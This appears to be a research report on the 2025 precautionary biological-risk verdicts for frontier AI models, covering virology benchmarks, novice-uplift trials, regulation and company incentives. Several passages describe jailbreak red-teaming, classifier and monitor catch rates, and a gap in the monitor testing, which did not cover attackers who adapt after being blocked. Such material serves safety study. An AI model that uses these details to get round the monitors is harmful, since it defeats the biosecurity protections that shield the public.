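In the survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task in virology. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, precautions could remove most of the additional risk, which is a reason to adopt them before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

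### From test scores to harm

Two assessments of the wider evidence reach nearly opposite conclusions about how much models like o3 could help an attacker. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND, argued that even models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They thought developers' safety assessments created a false sense of security by relying on poor tests and on the assumption that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop beginners.

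The RAND researchers examined a past case in which a terrorist succeeded at complex chemistry, and earlier efforts to document difficult laboratory work. From these they listed the elements of success that a model can describe in words. They then prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B about a virology test case and judged their guidance accurate.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, OpenAI should not have cleared o3, and the precautionary verdicts of 2025 came at least a generation of models too late. But accurate guidance in a conversation with researchers does not show that a novice would ask the right questions, notice mistakes or carry out the work. The argument influenced at least one developer. In the Grok 4 card, xAI cited a first version, posted in June 2025, for the claim that leading models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to making biological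 weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said only that they could not rule this out, but xAI stated it as fact and still rated Grok 4 low-risk.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, thought the evidence much weaker. They argued that anyone who says a model increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. An attacker usually needs information early on, but must still obtain materials, work in a suitable laboratory, produce the agent and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how a model's information affects these later stages.

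They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The only one that reported clear potential for uplift involved a small group of students and did not compare the models with the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported minor uplift from Claude 3 but did not say whether it was statistically significant.

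These results concern models well behind o3, and Anthropic's later planning trial with Opus 4 found a much larger effect, so the empirical part of the review was out of date by mid-2025. (Some of its contributors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and would bear the cost of stricter rules.) But the review's argument about the missing link between information and harm does not depend on the model, because a VCT score of 44%, or even 71%, does not show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

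The two assessments differ mainly on how much of the necessary skill a model can convey in words. Brent and McKelvey believed a model could convey enough to guide a motivated user, while Peppin and colleagues considered specialist training and access to well-equipped laboratories formidable barriers. The VCT can't settle this disagreement because it measures whether a model knows what went wrong in an experiment, not whether a beginner could fix it.

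SecureBio largely accepts this limitation of its own test. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, it acknowledged that the link between test performance and potential harm is "poorly understood". It defended such tests because they cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large laboratory trial, and because developers can run them again on each new model. It also warned that usefulness may jump even while scores rise smoothly, as happened when AI coding tools became good enough for everyday work. Two models with similar scores could therefore differ sharply in usefulness, and the scores would not show where the jump occurred.

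Like Epoch AI, SecureBio treats a low score as evidence of low risk. It added that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly restricting a harmless one. On that reasoning, OpenAI did not have to conclude from o3's high virology score that the model was dangerous, but it had one less reason to call it safe.

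## Safeguards, regulation and reputation as causes of the timing

Test scores only partly explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High but o3 as below High, and Anthropic decided to protect its next top model before it had judged Claude Opus 4. Factors other than the tests may therefore have contributed to these decisions. By mid-2025 the companies had new safeguards running, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States were working on rules for advanced models. A cautious verdict could also affect a company's public reputation.

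| Date | Companies | Law and politics |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic describes planned ASL-3 safeguards | – |
| 14 November 2024 | – | First draft of the EU Code of Practice |
| 3 February 2025 | Anthropic presents its classifier research | – |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 with a biology monitor | – |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | – |
| 22 May 2025 | Verdict on Claude Opus 4 | US House votes to block state AI laws for ten years |
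| 17 June 2025 | – | California's expert group publishes its report |
| 1 July 2025 | – | US Senate removes the block on state laws |
| 9 July 2025 | – | Amendments turn SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| 10 July 2025 | – | Final EU Code of Practice |
| 17 July 2025 | Verdict on ChatGPT agent | – |
| 23 July 2025 | – | US AI Action Plan |
| 1 August 2025 | Verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | – |
| 2 August 2025 | – | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
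| 29 September 2025 | – | California's governor signs SB 53 |

Every day between 22 May and 2 August 2025 was within 13 days of some event in the right-hand column. A launch close to a political event is therefore very weak evidence that one caused the other. Better evidence would be a company document that names a law as a reason, or a verdict that changed when a bill did.

### Protections in place before the verdicts

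Anthropic was working on its ASL-3 protections at least seven months before it first used them. An October 2024 announcement on its policy page describes teams "developing and building" safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to vet customers who needed looser limits, screen conversations instantly, run slower checks afterwards, and set up a procedure for closing gaps quickly.

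The screening relies on *constitutional classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples it generated from a written list of forbidden, borderline and acceptable uses. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation. An updated version was similarly robust in artificial tests, with more moderate drawbacks. Anthropic therefore had a workable design about three weeks before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the classifiers.

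Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested the ASL-3 classifiers on 3.7 Sonnet and paid outsiders to find *universal jailbreaks*, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, not the other CBRN weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 new security controls to prevent theft of the model. In its policy, it had expected that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and 5.2% did.

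OpenAI had a biology monitor running even earlier, on o3, which it considered below its threshold. The day after o3's release, *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) described the monitor as a system for spotting and blocking prompts about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI had tested it on 309 unsafe conversations, which specialists had collected in about a thousand hours of trying to misuse the models. It caught all but four of them (98.7%). The test did not cover people who change tactics after the monitor blocks them, and OpenAI relied on human reviewers for those cases.

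By 18 June, OpenAI had monitors on every product that used its most advanced models. It said that running early versions on o3 and other models had helped it improve the technology and fix problems in its human review. A month later, it released ChatGPT agent with safeguards that screened all the agent's traffic. OpenAI wrote that these safeguards built on "more than a year of efforts".

Google's safeguards are harder to date. Its safety council reviewed a safety case for Deep Think before launch, so Google must have had protections to describe by then, but the review does not show when Google built them.

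All three companies had safeguards in place when they announced their verdicts. Their policies would have produced this pattern whatever their motives, and outsiders might never have learned of a verdict that kept a model off the market.

### What precaution cost

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the early 2025 system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The added computation was probably the heavier burden. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that needs 23.7% more computation per request can serve about 19% fewer requests (1 ÷ 1.237 ≈ 0.81).

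The production system may have had smaller drawbacks than the research version. In May 2025 Anthropic called the extra computation "moderate" and reported significantly fewer mistaken refusals than in the research phase, but gave no numbers for either.

Safeguards came to need very little computation only after the verdicts, too late to have influenced a decision in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a lightweight first check reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second check that uses more computation. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimated that the system would add about 1% to the computation for Opus 4.

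OpenAI published the accuracy of its monitors for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then assesses whether an answer is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous, so about a third of the answers blocked in that test were harmless. Ordinary use should produce fewer mistakes, but OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block safe requests.

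Biologists bore much of this burden. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed practical help with dual-use work, meaning work that could serve both good and harmful ends. Its definition of high-risk dual-use work includes research on vaccines and medicines. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version but was still setting up the programme at launch. Anthropic already had a procedure for exempting trusted organisations from some of its filters.

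By the summer of 2025, a precautionary verdict cost less than before because the companies had already paid for most of the safeguard engineering and could not recover that money by clearing a model. Only the running costs still depended on the decision. In the earlier cost illustration, this lowers *C*, so a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify precaution. Anthropic's remaining cost was still substantial. If production costs were anywhere near the research figure, the company accepted a noticeable loss of computing capacity for a model that might not have needed the protection.

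### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic made part of its ASL-3 standard easier to meet. The standard covers both misuse of the product and theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without filters. The amendment narrowed the list of people Anthropic had to protect the weights from.

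The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The standard still covered other employees, criminal groups, terrorists and most hackers.

Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote, but the exclusion is large if most of its researchers can request that access. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of stealing a model, but gave no figure.

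Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the biological threat it had in mind requires many people to have an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. This argument is reasonable for novices, who would normally use the public product. But a thief who wanted the model for commercial reasons might still let it spread. Anthropic wrote in its own safeguards report that stolen weights could give malicious users the unlimited access that its biological threat scenarios depend on.

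Six weeks earlier, in March 2025, Anthropic had dropped another condition, its promise to define the tests for each higher safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, a first ASL-3 model would have required finished tests for ASL-4. Anthropic considered the promise unnecessarily complex, but it also added a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

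Both amendments reduced the burden of placing a model under ASL-3. Without the May amendment, Anthropic might have had to strengthen its defences against its own staff, adopt temporary measures or delay the launch. It might also have been tempted to argue that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. The May amendment looks suspicious mainly because it is unknown whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording.

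The amendment was very probably connected with the launch, because only eight days separated them and Anthropic had revised the policy only twice since 2023. Some of the connection may be innocent, since a company about to apply a standard for the first time has good reason to read its wording closely. But the sequence fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic waited for finished safeguards and then discovered a danger. By May it had already decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model, and it adjusted the standard to suit a verdict it expected to give.

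### Readiness or preparation

Having safeguards ready did not by itself lead OpenAI or Anthropic to a precautionary verdict. OpenAI did not give o3 one in April, although the model's monitor was running and the company had already described its models as on the cusp of High. Anthropic likewise left Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although it had working classifiers on the day it released the model.

A supporter of the readiness explanation could reply that OpenAI's safeguards were incomplete in April. A High verdict would also have required a formal safeguards report, and the models' own training was weaker. On difficult prompts written by specialists, o4-mini, which OpenAI released with o3, responded safely 77.9% of the time without help from the monitors, compared with OpenAI's figure of 87.9% for ChatGPT agent. The company therefore had a stronger case for releasing a High model in July than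 in April. Sonnet 4 can fit the explanation too, because the cost of running the classifiers probably mattered more for a cheaper, mid-sized model.

Alternatively, the companies may have built safeguards because they saw the capability coming. Their documents directly support this. In April OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold soon and was "intensifying" its investment in safeguards "in preparation". Anthropic's February forecast about its next model also supports this explanation. If so, rising test scores caused both the safeguards and the verdicts, which arrived together because the companies had planned it that way.

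Companies describe their own planning in flattering terms, but they published these forecasts before the verdicts, when the forecasts could still have proved wrong. Only the timing supports the idea that safeguards gave the companies a motive for their verdicts. Having safeguards ready probably helped determine which model received the first precautionary verdict, because a company without them had a strong reason to clear one more model. It explains much less convincingly why companies reached such verdicts at all.

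### Three sets of rules

The European Union, California and the US government all published or advanced plans for AI in the summer of 2025. The plans all mentioned biological risk, but the measures in them were very different.

| Plan | What it asks about biological risk | Legal force in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models assess whether these could help people to make CBRN weapons, allow a safety margin and report to the EU's AI Office | A voluntary way to meet duties that began on 2 August, with fines possible only from August 2026 |
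| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and report serious incidents | None until 1 January 2026 |
| US AI Action Plan | Government experts test leading models for national security risks, and federally funded researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | No new duties for AI developers |

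**The EU Code** is the most likely influence on the verdicts. Independent experts drafted it between November 2024 and July 2025 with comments from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Code requires a safety margin, which resembles the reasoning behind a precautionary verdict, since a developer that must allow for uncertainty will find it harder to clear a model after an ambiguous test.

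However, the order of events does not fit the regulatory explanation well. Anthropic's rule that a model must be "sufficiently far" below the threshold took effect a month before the first draft of the Code, and its verdict on Opus 4 came seven weeks before the final text. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent a week after the final text, but it had issued its forecast in June and had been working on the safeguards for over a year.

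Google released Deep Think on 1 August, one day before the EU duties began. Models already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply, so Google may have had a reason to launch before the duties began, if Deep Think counted as a separate model. The later deadline gave Google no reason to announce that it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

The final version of SB 53 could not have influenced the verdict on Opus 4, because until 9 July the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing centre. Companies could still have expected some law from California, whose governor had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024.

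In California, the clearest connection is that the companies' warnings became an argument for regulation, rather than regulation prompting the warnings. On 17 June, an expert group convened by the governor reported that evidence of models adding to CBRN risks from novices had grown since its March draft. The group drew partly on the companies' own test reports. Warnings that lawmakers took seriously would be expected to have this effect, and it does not show that the companies issued them for that purpose.

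The AI Action Plan came after two of the three verdicts and was milder than the warnings might have led people to expect, since it set no capability threshold that would require developers to add safeguards. Its proposal on DNA suppliers resembled OpenAI's June request for stronger screening that would build on a recent executive order. Companies that make DNA bear most of the costs of such screening.

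Neither Anthropic's safeguards report nor OpenAI's system card cites a law as a reason for the verdict. Politics did influence the policies behind the verdicts, however. Anthropic wrote that it designed its policy "in the spirit of" a proposal by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. The policy also helped the company keep promises it had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. It required Anthropic to notify the US government if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2.

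Government pressure over several years thus helped to produce the rules that the companies applied in 2025. There is little support for the more specific claim that the companies timed their verdicts to influence a particular law, and it is difficult to test because any political event can be interpreted as a motive. On the day Anthropic announced its verdict on Opus 4, for example, the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Opponents of the measure could have cited a warning about biological weapons as a sign that AI was dangerous, but supporters could equally have cited it as a sign that companies were already managing the danger.

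### Accusations of marketing and regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products. A frightening warning can make a model seem exceptionally powerful. It can also encourage *regulatory capture*, in which established companies obtain rules that suit them and burden their competitors.

The best-known accusations were about other warnings:

- Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large technology companies were promoting fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.
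- David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about the general dangers of AI.
- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in November 2025 after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign.

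Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups with that law, but it does not address the possible benefits to the company's image.

The companies saw advantages in being known for safety. Anthropic hoped that its policy would become a prototype for other developers and might inform regulators. OpenAI wrote in its June forecast that safety and security were becoming services that would "pencil out for investors". These remarks do not show whether the hope of benefiting from precaution affected how anyone read a test result.

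People who examined the 2025 verdicts in detail, such as Stein-Perlman and the researchers at Epoch AI, broadly accepted the precaution. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies had cleared other models too easily. They were all already worried about AI risk, so their approval is weaker evidence than a sceptic's would be. But they based their views on the results, while the general accusations are about the companies' motives.

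The Nuclear Threat Initiative defended OpenAI most warmly. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* called the company's approach "commendable", but Teran also asked in it how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could detect a malicious user. Teran supports precaution in principle and largely accepts OpenAI's account of its tests, so the article cannot settle whether the agent was more dangerous than o3.

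Marketing may have influenced how prominently a company presented its verdict, but it explains little about which models received one. The companies' behavior would have been odd if the verdicts had been mainly marketing. OpenAI waited five months before claiming the more dramatic label, Google reported its doubts in a table in a model card, and xAI, whose model had the highest virology scores, rated that model's risk as low.

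### The incentive to report less

Critics who call the verdicts marketing assume that a company gains from declaring its model dangerous. Epoch AI's concern that developers may test or report too little implies the opposite incentive. A precautionary verdict brings extra computation, refusals and possible delay, and it could drive away biologists, who would find the model less useful than a competitor's.

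Epoch AI's survey is consistent with this. Four of the eight developers it covered, including xAI, had disclosed nothing about biological risk tests by June 2025. OpenAI's account of biological risk was substantially shorter for o3 and o4-mini than for the earlier o1 and o3-mini, although the newer models were more capable. Cost, haste or fear of revealing dangerous information could also explain these gaps. But if declaring a danger were a reliable way to win customers or favourable laws, more developers would probably have tried it.

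An admission is more credible when it burdens the company making it. Anthropic's verdict is fairly credible by this standard because it required extra computation and a large security programme, though the May amendment reduced the burden. OpenAI's verdict was less of a burden because much of the monitoring was already running on o3, but it still brought stricter training, a formal safeguards report and more complaints from legitimate users.

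Outside testing would reduce the need to guess at motives. Epoch AI thought that readers might reasonably trust government institutes, RAND or SecureBio more than the developers. But these organisations often lacked access to new models before release, and companies could run tests more easily on their own, so the models that needed comparing had rarely undergone the same tests. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody had published how well o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial, the test that counted most in the verdict on Opus 4.

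## The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with novices

Epoch AI had looked to trials with novices in real laboratories to answer questions that written tests could not. One such trial was already running when OpenAI and Google announced their verdicts. It began on 26 June 2025, five weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4, and ended on 22 August, three weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet.

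### The participants and their tasks

Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 people in the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to an AI group and 76 to an internet group.

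Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Hong and colleagues list only one of the three models with precautionary verdicts, Opus 4.

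The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, four hours on how to use AI models. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

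Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used unrelated materials for each task so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

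### Completion rates

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

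The researchers preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. These numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

Cell culture gave the strongest sign of uplift. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its higher completion rate narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in completion rates was significant, at 80% against 63%. This result is less reliable than the main comparison because it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result by chance more likely.

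The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for this ordering estimated the probability that AI helped people to progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

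### What the trial could exclude

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They chose the number of participants based on pilot work, which led them to expect that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. But DNA assembly was far harder than they had thought, and 18% of the internet group succeeded at it instead of the expected 58.5%.

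In the internet group, 6.6% of participants finished. At that baseline, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the share who finish to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17.5%.

The effects that the trial excludes depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In percentage points, the 95% interval for the main outcome runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9, which excludes anything near the 21.6-point gain the designers expected. As a ratio, the same expected effect is 40.4 ÷ 18.8, or about 2.1, which is well inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make a large share of beginners competent at laboratory work within eight weeks, but it cannot exclude that the models doubled a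 small chance of success.

For biological weapons, the ratio may matter more. If many people attempted something that hardly anyone succeeds at, doubling each person's chance would double the expected number of successes, even though nearly everyone would still fail.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. (The upper limit matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

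Both upper limits are just below the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic had accepted in its planning trial with Claude. By that standard, the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring about laboratory work, but it did not cover the other parts of an attack, and it pooled Opus 4 with weaker models.

### Smaller trials and computer-based tasks

Anthropic had run a similar trial in 2024 with eight people, some with access to a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested.

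The pilot had little chance of finding uplift because its participants could already succeed without help, which left little for a model to improve. In the 2025 trial's core sequence, so few people succeeded in either group that a difference was hard to detect. A good trial needs tasks of intermediate difficulty. Of the 2025 tasks, cell culture came closest to that, and the AI group's advantage was clearest there.

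Other hands-on evidence is limited. Hong and colleagues described earlier studies, including laboratory work by the UK AI Security Institute, as rare and either very small (ten people or fewer) or restricted to short tasks.

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked on longer design and coding tasks. The models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

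Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers called this 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was above the experts' average.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models helped less on this task because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left no literature search to do. That explanation fits SecureBio's findings about ChatGPT agent.

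Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. So even on computer-based tasks, which required no manual skill, novices obtained only part of what the models could provide.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

A written test usually gives partial credit, while an experiment fails if any necessary step fails. In Anthropic's planning trial, the plans written with Opus 4 had a high average score, but every one contained a critical failure. A model can therefore greatly improve a plan's score without making the plan succeed.

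Beginners also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the DNA task, models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct ones at similar rates. An expert might have caught these mistakes or asked questions that avoided them. Most biology tests use questions written by experts in technical language, so they measure how well a model answers someone who already knows what to ask.

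Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to show than to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, offers a related explanation. Existing tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. The paper is about AI agents that interpret data, but a novice who asks a model about a puzzling result faces the same difficulty.

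It is disputed how much of the gap came from a lack of hands-on skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step people can do entirely on a computer.

The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Since only 12 went on to succeed, the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, of which only some were right. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked:

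- Success rate on the original count: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%
- Success rate on the revised count: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

On the revised count, the practical work was a smaller barrier and poor advice was a larger one. The 41% doesn't show how the other participants would have done with better advice, because people who chose the right approach may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Still, the finding weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting against misuse as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

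### How the authors and others read the result

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, but may have given a modest benefit. They warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, put the likely uplift for the core sequence between 0.69 and 2.4, based on the combined statistical model. It expressed "some confidence" that there was no large effect and called for the trial to be repeated regularly.

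Most forecasters had expected higher completion rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 generalists with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

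Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey had underestimated how fast virology test scores would rise. This time, forecasters overestimated how much the models that achieved those scores would help a beginner. Both errors suggest that the virology test predicted practical danger less well than many people had assumed.

The result changed forecasters' estimates of the danger only a little. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would roughly double the risk.

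In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors thought the result showed that current models posed less risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. But the author also advised companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to build and they improve with use. On this view, a company could reasonably have adopted precautions in 2025 even if it had expected the trial to find little.

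Anthropic helped sponsor the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and staff from all three companies advised on its design. The funders had no authority over the trial. In September 2025, before the results were available, Anthropic wrote that they would be important to its risk assessment, and that the internet group's performance would show how far tacit knowledge holds beginners back. The results on tacit knowledge were mixed, as more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, but fewer than 7% completed the core sequence.

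### Time, motivation and skill with AI

People who think the trial understates the danger point first to its length. Someone planning an attack could spend many months on it, while participants had eight weeks and could not study the tasks between sessions. The AI group's better progress through the early steps suggests that more of its members might have finished with more time. But the internet group would have had more time too, so the ratio between the two groups could have grown or shrunk.

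Motivation is harder to reproduce. The organisers paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain much of the result. However, OpenAI's specialists had been most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying, and the average result for 77 volunteers is weak evidence of how such a person would do.

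The most important limitation is probably the participants' inexperience with AI. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph may be the best way to ask about a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models did better alone also suggests that more skilful users could have got more help. However, participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

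Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. These advantages probably raised completion rates in both groups, but their effect on the ratio between those rates is unclear.

SecureBio warned that a badly chosen design can lead people to conclude "no risk" when the right conclusion is "this design can't see the risk." That warning partly applies to the main outcome, because so few people completed it. It applies less to the combined estimate, which was based on much more of the data and still showed only a modest effect.

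### What a later null result says about the verdicts

The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices large practical uplift. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not made that claim, but xAI had come close. The trial makes xAI's view less plausible for laboratory work, although participants did not use xAI's models.

"We cannot rule it out" is a different kind of claim, because it describes what a company knew at the time. Evidence from 2026 cannot show that Anthropic could have ruled out the danger in May 2025. The statement would have been a mistake only if Anthropic already had good evidence of safety and ignored it. The written tests did not provide such evidence, and the only laboratory evidence Anthropic reported was a pilot with eight people.

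Even if the result had been available in 2025, it might not have changed the verdicts. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a company saw a 10% chance that its model tripled a novice's odds of success and otherwise expected no effect. The trial would miss such an effect 27% of the time. If there were no effect, it would correctly find nothing significant about 95% of the time. After a result that was not significant, the probability of a tripling would be

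(0.10 × 0.27) ÷ (0.10 × 0.27 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3%.

The trial would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time, so the same calculation gives about 7% for an effect of that size. The actual result is somewhat more reassuring, since the AI group finished slightly behind. But in the earlier cost illustration, precaution was worthwhile whenever the probability of dangerous uplift exceeded 2%. A company that reasoned this way could have accepted the trial's findings and still kept its safeguards.

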